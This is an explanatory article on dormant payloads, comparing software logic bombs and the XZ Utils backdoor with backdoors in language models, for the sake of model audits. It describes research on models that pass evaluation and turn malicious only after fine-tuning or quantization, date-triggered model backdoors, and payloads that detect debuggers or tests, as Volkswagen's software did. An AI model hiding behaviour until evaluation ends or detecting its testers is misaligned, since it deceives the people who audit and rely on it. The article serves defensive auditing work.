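# Dormant payloads in software and AI models: what logic bombs and the XZ Utils backdoor imply for model audits

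## What a dormant payload is, in software and in a model

A dormant payload is a harmful function in a computer program or AI model that stays inactive until some condition is met. Until then, the program runs as advertised and the model gives ordinary answers, so testing them through normal use reveals nothing wrong. Software engineers have dealt with such hidden code for decades. The problem is newer in AI models and in one respect worse, because researchers have built models that pass tests at release and misbehave only after a new owner retrains them on harmless data.

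### The basic terms

The payload is the harmful action, such as deleting a company's files, and the trigger is the condition that sets it off, such as a date or a typed phrase. A logic bomb is code that combines the two inside an otherwise useful program. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) security glossary defines a *logic bomb* as code that somebody inserted intentionally and that sets off a malicious function under specified conditions. In the standard example, a programmer hides a few lines of code that wipe the company's files if the programmer's own name ever disappears from the payroll. Secrecy also matters, so trial software that switches off half its features after a month is not usually a logic bomb, because the seller told the buyer about it.

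A time bomb is a logic bomb whose trigger is a date or a lapse of time. The term is also used for harmless test versions of software that stop working after a published date. Recent malicious examples come from NuGet, a public registry of ready-made components, or packages, for Microsoft's .NET platform. Pandya (2025), in *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads*, reported nine packages that work as advertised but also contain sabotage code. Most of them will start crashing the applications that use them after set dates in August 2027 and November 2028.

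A backdoor is a hidden function that gives its author access or control when triggered. A login program with a backdoor might accept one secret password for every account. A backdoor in a model gives its author control over the model's output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives the example of an image classifier that assigns the attacker's chosen label to any picture with a square of white pixels in it. It adds that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would run into it and grow suspicious.

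A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a component they obtain from someone else. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2021), defines the term more narrowly, covering only cases where an intruder compromises an honest vendor's software. Its example is SolarWinds, where intruders got into the company's network and altered its Orion software before the company sent it to customers. The NuGet packages fall outside this definition because their own publisher sabotaged them, but the people who downloaded them were in much the same position as SolarWinds' customers, so the broader sense is more useful to an auditor. It also covers AI models. Developers commonly build on models that other organisations have trained, and as Vassilev and colleagues point out, an attacker can offer a malicious one.

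### From source code to a running program

Programmers write source code, which is text. A trained reader can find and understand a line that amounts to "if today is later than 8 August 2027, stop the program". A project keeps its source in a repository, which records every change, who made it and when. For a release, the maintainers often package the source files into a release archive. A compiler and a set of scripts then translate the source into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. This step is called the build. The binary, or a package containing it, goes to a registry or a download site, usually with a cryptographic signature, and from there to the user's machine.

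An inspector can examine software at every stage of its production. In the repository, the inspector can read the code and use the history to find out who wrote a suspicious line and who approved it. The inspector also needs to compare the release archive with the repository file by file, because the two can differ. Part of the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression package, was in the release archive but not in the public repository. For the build, the inspector can read the scripts and repeat the process. If the build is reproducible, anyone who starts from the same source gets the same program bit for bit, so a mismatch means that something was added along the way. The binary is harder to inspect. Specialists can slowly turn machine instructions back into a rough approximation of the source code, and anyone can run the program in an isolated environment and watch what it does.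 A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file was harmless when it was signed.

Attackers have the same choice of stages. NHIMG, a site about the security of automated accounts, lists source repositories, build pipelines, package registries, signing processes and finished artefacts as places where someone can insert malicious logic. A check covers only the stage inspected, so an inspector who reads the repository carefully still can't tell from it whether a build server later in the process is compromised.

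The NuGet packages show how little there may be to find even at the right stage. Pandya puts the malicious part at about 20 lines among thousands of working ones. The same publisher had released three entirely legitimate packages, so a developer who checked the publisher's record would have found working software. But the 20 lines were in a form a person could read, which made it possible to report the exact trigger dates years ahead.

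### How a model is made and changed

A language model, the kind of AI system that generates text, consists mostly of numbers called weights, of which there may be billions. A comparatively small ordinary program turns a piece of text into numbers, multiplies and adds those with the weights in a fixed order, and turns the result back into text. Training sets the weights. It starts from values that produce gibberish, then repeatedly compares the output with examples and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the next output closer to them. Vassilev and colleagues divide training into pre-training, which gives the model general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data, and fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular task or field by training it further on data chosen for that purpose.

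Most organisations get involved in training a model at the fine-tuning stage. A hospital or a software firm, for example, downloads a model that someone else pre-trained and continues training it on its own data. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) set out to show that fine-tuning can change a model in ways that don't come from that data, though an organisation that picks the data and runs the training on its own machines would naturally assume otherwise.

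Quantization also changes the weights, but without any training. It stores each one at lower precision to save memory and often to speed the model up. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model with eight billion weights from roughly 16 gigabytes to roughly 4. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, so rounding changes almost every weight slightly. Some methods round by a fixed rule, while others use a sample of text to choose the rounding that disturbs the model least. *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) describes two more ways people modify finished models: pruning, which removes weights or whole blocks of them, and merging, which combines the weights of two or more models into one.

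The model an organisation runs is often not numerically identical to the one that the publisher released and somebody evaluated. Zhan and colleagues call this a "predictable mismatch", and an attacker who can guess what users will do to a model can prepare for it. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) had already demonstrated this with a language model that looks harmless at full precision and turns malicious when the user quantizes it. The attacker can publish the full-precision version, let it earn good scores on public tests, and wait for users to quantize it.

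In a program, a trigger has a specific location, such as a comparison with a date next to the instruction that does the damage. A model's weights are numbers such as 0.0173, and a single weight has no particular meaning on its own. What the model does with a sentence depends on an enormous number of multiplications taken together, and a planted behaviour can be spread across them. The small program that runs the weights is readable, but it can be identical for a clean model and a compromised one, so reading it does little to tell them apart. Vassilev and colleagues think that ordinary vulnerability scanning can manage some of the risks in a model file, but that finding planted behaviour needs new methods. They mention interpretability research, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a network compute, as one candidate. Weights may be readable in principle, but nobody can yet go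 through them as a reviewer goes through code and be confident of having seen everything.

### Conditions in the input and conditions in the artefact

A trigger can depend on input or on state, and for an auditor this difference matters more than the one between programs and models. An input condition depends on what the program or model receives while it runs, such as a phrase, a file or a network message. A date is also an input, because a program reads it from the computer's clock and a model typically gets it as text in the prompt. A state condition depends on the program or model itself, for instance whether anyone has altered the model's weights since release.

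A little notation makes the consequence plain. Write M for the artefact as the inspector receives it and M(x) for what it does with input x. With an input condition there is some particular input x* for which M(x*) is harmful. It may be very hard to guess, but it exists, and a tester who happened to try it would see the harm. With a pure state condition M(x) is harmless for every x, and the harm appears only in U(M), the artefact after some update U. A longer search through the inputs then finds nothing, because there is nothing in M to find by that route. The tester would have to change M. ("Every x" is an idealisation. What an experiment can show is that a compromised model looks like a clean one on the inputs somebody tried.)

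Take the date-triggered NuGet packages as the worked example of an input condition. Suppose a company installed one of them in 2024, tested its database functions and found that they worked. From the trigger date on, every database query carries a chance of about one in five of killing the application. Nobody has touched the package in the meantime, and the file that fails is the file the company tested; only the clock is different. A tester who had set the clock to 2029 could have seen the crash in 2024. A single query would have missed it four times out of five, and twenty queries about one time in a hundred. The same trick would have backfired on the ninth package, Sharp7Extend, which targets industrial controllers. According to Pandya its crashes begin on installation and stop in June 2028, so moving the clock forward would have switched them off. (It has another fault, commands that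 silently fail to reach the machinery, which sets in 30 to 90 minutes after the program starts.)

Models can also have date triggers of this kind. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues) describes a language model that behaves well until someone tells it that the year is 1984. The weights don't change, and a tester who thought of typing that year would get the bad behaviour.

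Gloaguen and colleagues built the clearest example of a payload with a state condition. The payload is mild, putting the brand name "McDonald" in the model's answers, and it appears only if the prompt contains a certain keyword and someone has already fine-tuned the model. On 1,500 test questions that all contained the keyword, the released model produced the brand name 0.1% of the time, or in one or two answers. A comparison model with nothing planted in it also scored 0.1%. Even an auditor who knew the keyword would therefore have had no reason to suspect the released model from this test.

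The owner then fine-tuned the model on a public set of programming exercises, and the same test gave an advertising rate of 68.1%, about a thousand answers out of 1,500. The rate was 40.1% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems and 49.2% after fine-tuning on medical questions. Without the keyword, it never rose above 0.4%. The comparison model went through the same fine-tuning and stayed at zero, so the advertising did not come from the new data. This is an update-activated backdoor, a planted behaviour that stays absent until someone changes the weights. The model was small, with about a billion weights, and experiments have to establish how far such results extend.

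This differs from a backdoor that merely survives fine-tuning, which the right input triggers before the update as well as after it. Vassilev and colleagues also cite research on backdoors of that kind, which are serious too.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, can also activate a payload without any training. Gloaguen and colleagues designed their attack with fine-tuning in mind, but in a version without the keyword, the brand name appeared in 0.3% of answers with the weights at 16 bits, 0.4% at 8 bits and 91.8% at 4 bits. An auditor who tested the 8-bit version and approved "the quantized model" would have been wrong about the 4-bit one. Image models can behave similarly. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports on two classifiers that were about equally accurate on normal pictures. One had an ordinary backdoor and responded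 to its trigger 94.9% of the time at full precision, while the other became vulnerable only at lower precision.

Programs can have something close to a state condition. An attacker could put half of a payload into one release and the other half into the next, with each half harmless alone. But an inspector with the source code can read the next release and list every line that changed. After fine-tuning, the corresponding list may contain billions of small numerical differences, and nobody can tell from reading it what the model will now do.

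If nobody has altered a program since it was inspected, the instructions now running are the ones the inspector examined, although a trigger date may have passed in the meantime. Once the owner fine-tunes or quantizes a model, however, the inspected weights are no longer in use. The clean result then carries over only if there is a separate reason to believe that the update could not have activated a payload.

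## What past software cases show about how hidden payloads are found

People have been finding dormant payloads in ordinary software for decades. Several cases went to court, so there are sworn accounts of who looked where and what they saw. The ten cases in the table range from a dismissed contractor's revenge to a convenience that a vendor's own engineers built in. XZ Utils is not included because it needs a longer explanation.

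| Case | Who planted it | How long it lay dormant | What it had passed | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega Engineering, 1996 | The system administrator | More than five months | No inspection on record | It deleted about 1,200 programs |
| Fannie Mae, 2008 | A contractor, on the day of his dismissal | Five days, out of a planned 14 weeks | Several daily runs of the script that contained it | An engineer happened to scroll to the end of the file |
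| Siemens, 2014–2016 | A contract programmer | About two years, with repeated malfunctions | Ordinary use; a password kept staff out of the code | It fired while the programmer was away |
| Eaton, 2019 | A senior developer | Unknown | Installation on production servers | Servers crashed |
| Borland InterBase, 1994–2000 | The vendor's engineers | About six years | Every release since 1994, then five months as public source code | A developer came across it in the code |
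| Linux kernel, 2003 | An unidentified intruder | About a day | Nothing; it bypassed review | An automatic check flagged the altered file |
| event-stream, 2018 | A volunteer who had taken over the package | About six weeks | Installation by a very large number of projects | A warning about an outdated function |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Intruders in the vendor's network | About nine months after release | The vendor's build and signing, and customers' security tools | An unfamiliar phone on an employee's account |
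| Newag trains, 2022 | Disputed; the manufacturer denies it | Unknown | Passenger service | Trains would not start after maintenance |
| NuGet packages, 2025 | The packages' publisher | A year or more, with most triggers still ahead | Publication and normal use | A security researcher examined them |

Four of these ten payloads were found because they fired: those at Omega, Siemens and Eaton, and the one in the Newag trains. The event-stream and SolarWinds payloads were found when somebody followed up a small oddity. At Fannie Mae and in InterBase, somebody came upon the code while working on something else. Checks set up in advance found only two payloads. A comparison of copies exposed the Linux change, and planned review exposed the NuGet packages. SolarWinds is hard to place and could also count as a fifth firing, since the intruders were already using their access when a customer noticed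 them.

### Payloads that fired

Omega Engineering, a New Jersey maker of industrial instruments, lost its design and production programs on 31 July 1996, three weeks after it fired Timothy Lloyd, its only system administrator. According to the trial evidence summarised in the appeal ruling, *United States of America v. Timothy Lloyd* (Sloviter, 2001), a data-recovery expert found commands that would delete the files as soon as anyone logged on after 30 July. The expert testified that someone had tested them on 21 February, 21 April and 30 May, and Lloyd's time cards recorded late evenings on or just before those dates. According to the prosecutors' press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, all three tests worked, Lloyd restored the data, and the company noticed nothing.

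The defence disputed much of this. The prosecution said that only Lloyd had top-level access to the network and that nobody oversaw his work on the backups. But one of the government's witnesses conceded that at least seven employees had that access, and a defence witness who had helped install the network testified that everyone who logged on had it. The jury convicted Lloyd. The trial judge then ordered a new trial because a juror had seen a news report about a computer virus, but the appeals court reinstated the verdict, according to Computerworld's *Court reinstates guilty verdict on computer saboteur*.

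A hidden payload at Siemens caused malfunctions that the company paid to repair for two years before it found the cause. David Tinley, a contract employee in Pennsylvania, wrote programs that malfunctioned after a set date. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019), the company did not know why they failed and called Tinley in to fix them. SecurityWeek adds that the programs were password-locked spreadsheets for managing orders. In May 2016 one failed while Tinley was out of town, so he gave the staff the password, and they found the logic bombs. Until then, only Tinley, who had caused the fault, had investigated it. An auditor who notices something odd in a model and accepts its supplier's explanation is in much the same position as Siemens was.

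Davis Lu, a senior developer at Eaton, lost some responsibilities and system access in a 2018 reorganisation. Eaton's production servers crashed on 4 August 2019, and independent engineers worked on the problem from the start. According to the indictment, as summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*, the company found unauthorised code that trapped a server in an endless loop and code that deleted files belonging to users' profiles. PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'* reports that the engineers investigating the crashes found the code running under Lu's user ID.

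Lu also wrote a kill switch that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account, which is close to the textbook logic bomb that checks the payroll for its author's name. It fired on 9 September, five weeks after the crashes, when the company put him on leave. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, which announced his four-year prison sentence in August 2025, reports that the kill switch affected thousands of users around the world. Finding one payload is poor evidence that there isn't a second. It is unclear whether the engineers had missed the kill switch, the worst of Lu's sabotage, in five weeks of investigation or had found it and failed to disarm it.

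In the Polish case, an independent workshop, SPS, had a contract to maintain several Impuls trains built by Newag. After SPS serviced them, the trains would not start, although nothing seemed to be broken. SPS hired three members of the security group Dragon Sector, who extracted the software from the trains' computers and analysed it. In December 2023 they reported that some versions would immobilise a train that had stood for long enough at the coordinates of a competitor's workshop. Newag denied having put any such function in its software and took the researchers to court. Neither a test run on Newag's own premises nor years of carrying passengers could have met the reported condition.

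### Small symptoms

event-stream was a package for the Node.js programming platform, with well over a million downloads a week. Its author had lost interest in it and handed it to a volunteer who offered to help. In autumn 2018 the package began to pull in a second one, flatmap-stream, which contained an encrypted payload. The decryption succeeded only inside one particular product, the Copay bitcoin wallet, where the code tried to steal users' funds. Everywhere else it did nothing, so almost everyone who tested event-stream would have found a working package.

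The attacker had used an old decryption function, though, and a new release of Node.js that October printed a warning whenever a program called it. Developers saw the warning in an unrelated tool and traced it through the tool's components to flatmap-stream, whose published file contained code that was missing from the public repository. The warning was unrelated to the payload's purpose and appeared even on machines where the payload could never have run. This is encouraging, because it means the code that checked the payload's trigger condition could be noticed even where the condition was not met.

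The intruders' later activity led to the discovery of the backdoor in SolarWinds' Orion software. The malicious code carried the vendor's valid signature and waited up to two weeks after installation before contacting the intruders. As many as 18,000 customers installed an affected version, including the security company FireEye. In late 2020, FireEye staff questioned an employee about a second phone registered for logging in to the employee's account, which the employee had not registered. Investigators traced the intrusion to FireEye's Orion server, took the software apart and found the backdoor.

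Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2023 that the US Justice Department had noticed strange traffic from an Orion server about six months before FireEye discovered the backdoor. The department brought in outside experts and asked SolarWinds for help, and nobody found the cause. FireEye also started from a real anomaly, but it got further largely because its investigators went on to suspect the supplier's signed software.

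### People who came upon the code

Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, dismissed a contractor named Rajendrasinh Makwana early in the afternoon of 24 October 2008 but left his computer access open until late that evening. In *United States of America v. Rajendrasinh Babubhai Makwana*, FBI agent Nye gave a sworn account of what followed. Makwana's account logged on to a server at 2:53 p.m. Destructive code was added to a script that ran at nine every morning to check storage connections, at the bottom, below about a page of blank lines. The code checked the date each morning and stopped, but on 31 January it would have wiped the data on about 4,000 servers. Five days after Makwana left, a senior engineer who had the script open scrolled to the bottom "only by chance" and found the code. A jury convicted Makwana, and in *United States v. Rajendrasinh Makwana* (2011) the appeals court upheld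 his conviction and 41-month sentence.

The engineers' response was much more systematic than the discovery. They locked down the servers and restored two copies of the development server, from 21 and 25 October. The later copy contained a hidden directory that the earlier one lacked. Login records then linked the change to Makwana's account and laptop. Staff also checked all 4,000 servers and every legitimate script twice. The company could evidently compare its scripts from one day to the next, and a nightly comparison would probably have caught the addition without relying on luck.

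The InterBase backdoor lasted much longer. From 1994, every version of InterBase, a Borland database product, accepted one fixed user name and password that gave full control of any database. Borland's own staff had put it there, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Borland/Inprise Interbase SQL database server contains backdoor superuser account with known password* (2001). They added it because the program kept its list of users in a database and needed a way to open that database before it could check who the user was.

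Jim Starkey, who originally created InterBase, described the discovery in a message to other developers, *The Borland Back Door* (Starkey, 2001). Borland published the source code in July 2000. Volunteers began developing a free version called Firebird from it, and in the week before Christmas one of them "stumbled into the code" and understood what it meant. The developers also found a second hidden function, which deleted a database file while the server was running. Its author had documented it in the comments, with a signature, a date and a note that no customer should ever learn of it. Both functions had gone out in every version for six years.

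Starkey estimated that a programmer who knew only that a backdoor existed could find it in the source in about five minutes, so the volunteers kept quiet until they had a repair ready. Shankland (2001), in *Science and Engineering News*, reported that the password was also stored as plain text in the compiled program and that CERT described it as easy to find. The backdoor remained in the shipped product for six years and in the published source for another five months because nobody had set out to find it. Schneier (2001), in *Back Door Security Threat in Interbase Teaches Broader Lessons*, concluded that publishing source code gets more people to examine it but guarantees nothing, and added that nobody could tell whether criminals had found the password first.

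### Comparison and planned review

In 2003 the Linux kernel developers kept their main source code in a system called BitKeeper and a second copy in another system, CVS, for people who disliked BitKeeper. On 5 November Larry McVoy, whose company ran the service, announced that somebody had directly altered a file in the CVS copy. The company checked the files after each transfer, and the check had flagged this one (McVoy 2003, *BK2CVS problem*). The change carried a regular developer's user name and a harmless comment about having worked on the wrong file. According to Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, the change had no link to an approval record and did not appear in the main repository.

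McVoy at first treated it as a break-in that his company had cleaned up. Developers on the mailing list took another two hours to work out what the new lines did. The lines looked like a check for an invalid combination of options, but they had a single equals sign where a comparison needs two, so they gave administrator rights to any program that used the combination. "Good eyes, I missed that," McVoy replied. The automatic check had found the file without anyone having to understand the code, and people who could read it then recognised the attack. Either step alone would have been weaker. Without the check, a reviewer skimming thousands of lines could easily have overlooked the missing equals sign.

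Another developer thanked McVoy for the extra checks and wrote that they had probably saved Linux a lot of grief. That may overstate their effect, because Torvalds (2003), who leads the project, said the change could not have reached a released kernel. He explained that releases drew on emailed patches and BitKeeper, never on the CVS copy. The people at risk were those who took their source from CVS.

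Such a comparison requires two copies that should be identical. It can show that a downloaded model matches the published one, but it doesn't help once the owner has fine-tuned the model.

The NuGet packages are the only case in the table in which somebody found malicious code by looking for it. Pandya, who works for Socket, an outside firm that examines public packages, found it when most of the triggers were still two or three years away. This planned review took place after publication, when the packages had been available for a year or more and people had already installed them.

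### Volkswagen, a product that recognised its test

Unlike a typical logic bomb, which stays harmless until triggered, the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars allowed harmful emissions in normal driving and suppressed them when it detected a test. The US Environmental Protection Agency explained in September 2015 that the software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to judge whether an official test was under way. During a test, a car follows a fixed speed pattern on rollers and the steering wheel barely moves. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold such cars in the United States from model year 2009 to 2015, and every model had passed the official test.

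Engineers at West Virginia University found the difference between laboratory and road emissions without seeing any of the software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned them to test diesel cars in real driving and expected fairly clean results. They fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them in cities, on motorways and in the hills. Both Volkswagens passed on rollers in a California laboratory, but on the road one exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and the other by 5 to 20. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

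The BMW was an important control. It went through the same procedure and its emissions were low, so Volkswagen could not blame the portable instruments or say that any diesel does badly in the hills. The explanation had to lie in the Volkswagens, but it took well over a year to come out. After the university published its figures in May 2014, Volkswagen put them down to technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and still found too much pollution. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its next model year. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) later located the responsible code in the engine software.

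If Volkswagen is included in the table, planned checks account for three of the eleven discoveries. But the road test succeeded because the engineers tested the cars in the conditions that mattered, regardless of what they expected to find, and they were not searching for hidden code.

### How far "by accident" is true

Only two of the ten cases, Fannie Mae and InterBase, were discovered by accident in the strict sense that somebody came upon the code while doing other work. Schneier (2009), in *Thwarting an Internal Hacker*, called the Fannie Mae discovery "pure luck", and the FBI's account supports this. In a looser sense, two more discoveries were accidental: event-stream, because Node.js happened to start its warnings a few weeks after the attack, and Siemens, because Tinley happened to be away. The Linux discovery was not an accident, because McVoy's company had built a check to flag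 that kind of discrepancy, even though nobody was expecting a backdoor that day.

The accidental discoveries also depended on people who could understand the code they found. The engineer at Fannie Mae could read the script, knew what it should contain, and had supervisors who would lock down the servers in response. The Firebird developer could read the database engine's code. Both came across the hidden code by chance, but reading it was enough to reveal the problem. Someone who happened to open a file of model weights at the right place would learn very little from it.

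The larger problem is that the count covers only famous cases, and a case becomes famous when it does damage, ends in a prosecution or makes a good story. The count leaves out suspicious changes that reviewers rejected and payloads that nobody has found. Even a well-known case can leave an incomplete record. A logic bomb struck the brokerage UBS PaineWebber in March 2002. According to SANS's *Information Ordnance*, which an investigator on the case wrote, recovery cost about $3 million and the company never reported the losses that followed over the next years.

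For any route of discovery, the number of public cases is N × p, where N is the number of payloads found that way and p is the share of them that anybody publicises. The table gives a rough idea of N × p, but not of N or p separately, so very different situations could produce the same record. In one invented example, attackers plant 100 payloads. Reviewers remove 60 and publicise 3 of them, 20 fire and 12 of those make the news, 5 are found by chance and 4 of those become public, and 15 stay hidden. In a second example, attackers plant 300 payloads. Reviewers find 3, 12 fire, 4 are found by chance, all 19 become public, and 281 stay hidden. Both examples leave a public record of 12 firings, 4 chance discoveries and 3 successful reviews, but reviewers caught 60% of the payloads in the first and 1% in the second.

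Planned review shouldn't be abandoned because of its low score in the table, but a lack of past discoveries is no reason to trust it either. The dormancy periods are also an unreliable guide, and probably too short, because the table includes only cases whose dormancy has ended. If nobody at Socket had examined the NuGet packages, most of them would still look like ordinary working software today.

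## The XZ Utils backdoor: the checks it passed and the symptoms that exposed it

The XZ Utils compression package includes a library, liblzma, that other programs load to compress or unpack data. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). In February and March 2024 one of its two maintainers published two releases containing a backdoor into servers that installed them. The engineer who found the backdoor and the other maintainer, whom the attacker had deceived, both wrote down what they had checked and what they had let pass, so an auditor can learn more from this case than from most.

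### How the attacker came to make the releases

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009, unpaid and mostly alone. On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a first patch to the project's mailing list, adding a small file of settings for text editors. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) documents the account's later activity. Tan's next patch fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. More small, useful changes followed, and Collin accepted the first of these in February 2022.

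In April a newcomer called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four. In May another newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow and mentioned that Tan might take a bigger role. Kumar then wrote that Collin had lost interest. Collin replied that he hadn't, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and reminded people that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens sympathised, and in the same message suggested handing over one of the two versions, since "the community desires more". By 29 June Collin was describing Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already". The journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked data. Cox thinks somebody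 probably invented these people to put pressure on Collin.

Tan gained control gradually. By the end of December 2022, Tan could add changes to the repository directly. In March 2023, Tan became the contact for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds open-source programs many malformed inputs and reports the crashes. Cox dates Tan's first release to the same month, but according to Collin's later notes on Tukaani, the project's website, Tan signed that release's version label in the repository while Collin still made the archives. Tan made and signed the archives from version 5.4.3 on. In January 2024, the project's web page moved to GitHub, where Tan controlled it.

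Nearly all of Tan's work was legitimate. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Tan across several projects. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) sorted the lines that Tan changed in XZ Utils by type and found more lines of documentation and translations than of program code. They classified eight commits (recorded changes to a repository), all from 2024, as malicious.

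Tan added the payload on 23 February 2024 and released version 5.6.0 the next day. Debian added it to its unstable edition, where new software goes first, on 26 February, and by the 27th Tan was emailing a Fedora packager about Fedora 40. On 29 February a developer proposed removing liblzma from the library that connects other programs to systemd, which starts and supervises services on most Linux systems. This change would have cut off the backdoor's route into servers. On 4 March memory errors in the new version of liblzma began to show up on Red Hat's distributions. Tan released version 5.6.1 on 9 March, with a revised payload that no longer caused the errors. Later that month an account called Hans Jansen asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and several other unknown accounts supported the request. Debian did so on 27 March, and the next day Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same.

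Also on 28 March, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, privately warned Debian and other distributions. He published the warning on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). By then, the affected versions had reached mostly pre-release systems, including Debian's unstable and testing editions and the Fedora 40 beta. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

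### How the payload reached the login server

The target was sshd, the OpenSSH program that lets administrators log in to a machine remotely. On its own, sshd doesn't use liblzma, the XZ compression library. But Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify sshd to notify systemd once it has started, and the systemd library they used for this loaded liblzma. Once inside sshd, the payload replaced a function that sshd calls to verify a cryptographic key. Anyone holding the attacker's private key could then run commands on the machine without logging in, while other people's logins worked as before.

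The attacker hid the payload in test data. A compression project needs odd and damaged files to check that its software can handle them. According to a note in the XZ repository, written long before Tan arrived, people had made many of these files by hand, and there was no better source for them than the files themselves. Tan added two more, one named as a corrupt file and the other as a large valid one, which together contained the disguised payload.

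An altered copy of a standard build script activated the payload. The script was in the release archives but not in the public repository. Archives routinely include generated scripts that the repository lacks, so the extra file did not stand out. During a build, the altered script extracted further instructions from the test files. These checked a set of conditions and, if all of them held, added the payload to liblzma. Collin has left the test files in the project's history because they are harmless without the altered script. A reviewer who went through the repository would have seen the payload as meaningless bytes, with no nearby code that used it.

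The payload also needed to run early, before sshd locks the table of addresses it uses to find its functions. A June 2023 change submitted by Hans Jansen made that possible by letting liblzma choose the fastest version of a calculation for the processor at start-up. The backdoor took over the routine that makes this choice. Przymus and Durieux can't tell whether the change was an honest improvement or part of the plan. Contributions from his account stopped after the backdoor was discovered.

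### The conditions under which it stayed inactive

Freund's message lists two sets of conditions, one for building the library and one for loading it into a program. An investigator had to meet all of them to see anything wrong.

| Condition for the backdoor to work | What an investigator saw if it did not hold |
|---|---|
| The builder used a release archive | A library built from the public repository was clean |
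| The build was for 64-bit x86 Linux, with the GNU compiler and linker | Builds for other processors or with other tools were clean |
| The build was part of making a Debian or RPM package | Compiling the same archive by hand gave a clean library |
| The program loading the library was sshd, under its usual path | Other programs that used the library ran normally |
| The environment named no terminal type | A server started by hand from a command line ran at normal speed |
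| The environment named a language | A server started with every setting cleared ran at normal speed |
| Tracing and profiling of library loading were off | The standard tools for watching a library load made the symptom disappear |
| The payload's checks found no debugger | Under one debugger, and sometimes under another, the server looked clean |

The list may be incomplete. Freund wrote that there were other checks he had not fully traced, and that program names other than sshd might also have worked.

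The package-build condition is particularly relevant to model audits because it behaves much like a trigger that depends on the artefact's state. The source archive did nothing by itself, and whether it produced a harmful library depended on how the recipient built it. Freund thought the condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. A cautious engineer who compiled the archive privately and tested the result would have tested a different library from the one Debian shipped.

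The start-up conditions depend on input, though few testers would think of a terminal setting as an input. A server started by a person at a keyboard normally has a terminal, but one that starts automatically does not. Debuggers and tracing tools are also common during an investigation but rare in normal operation. By checking for these signs, the payload could detect an investigation much as Volkswagen's software detected an emissions test.

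Some of the concealment was accidental. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), Freund said that rebuilding the library sometimes removed the backdoor and rebuilding it again brought it back, partly because of a bug that appeared when the build ran too many jobs at once. Several times he thought he had an ordinary explanation, then found something else odd.

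### What Freund noticed, and what an audit would have measured

Freund was measuring a very small change in PostgreSQL's speed and needed the machine to be idle, but sshd kept using a surprising amount of processor time. Strangers on the internet were trying to log in, as they do on any reachable server, but they were giving wrong user names and failing at once, which should have taken almost no processor time. Freund has said repeatedly that he noticed the half-second login delay later, though the popular version of the story, which *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026) still tells, begins with that delay.

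He ran a profiler, a tool that shows which functions a program spends its time in. It attributed much of the time to liblzma but could not name the function, which was strange because he had installed the information needed to name it. He then remembered an earlier warning from Valgrind, a tool that reports a program's memory errors as it runs. In a comment on *A backdoor in xz* on the news site LWN, he wrote (as andresfreund, 2024) that the discovery "Really required a lot of coincidences".

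The half-second delay helped Freund once he was already suspicious. A login attempt under a nonexistent user name failed after 0.299 seconds with the clean library and 0.807 seconds with the backdoored one. Even asking sshd to print its help text took about half a second with the backdoor active, compared with about a hundredth of a second with it inactive. That gave him a quick way to tell whether the backdoor was on, so he could change one setting at a time and find out which ones switched it off.

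An audit could easily have included the login test, which needs only one machine, two versions of the library and a stopwatch. The gap in total time is obvious, but the client's processor time was 0.202 seconds in both runs, so a tester who recorded only that figure would have found no difference. Neither would a tester who started the server from a terminal. It's also hard to see why anyone would have timed failed logins after an update to a compression library, unless a policy required timing everything that loads the library.

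An audit is less likely to check for high processor use on an idle machine. Freund told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that an open web browser would have hidden it on most computers. His machine had no graphical interface running, and he had turned off the processor's temporary speed boost to make his benchmarks steadier, which also made the suspicious bursts last longer.

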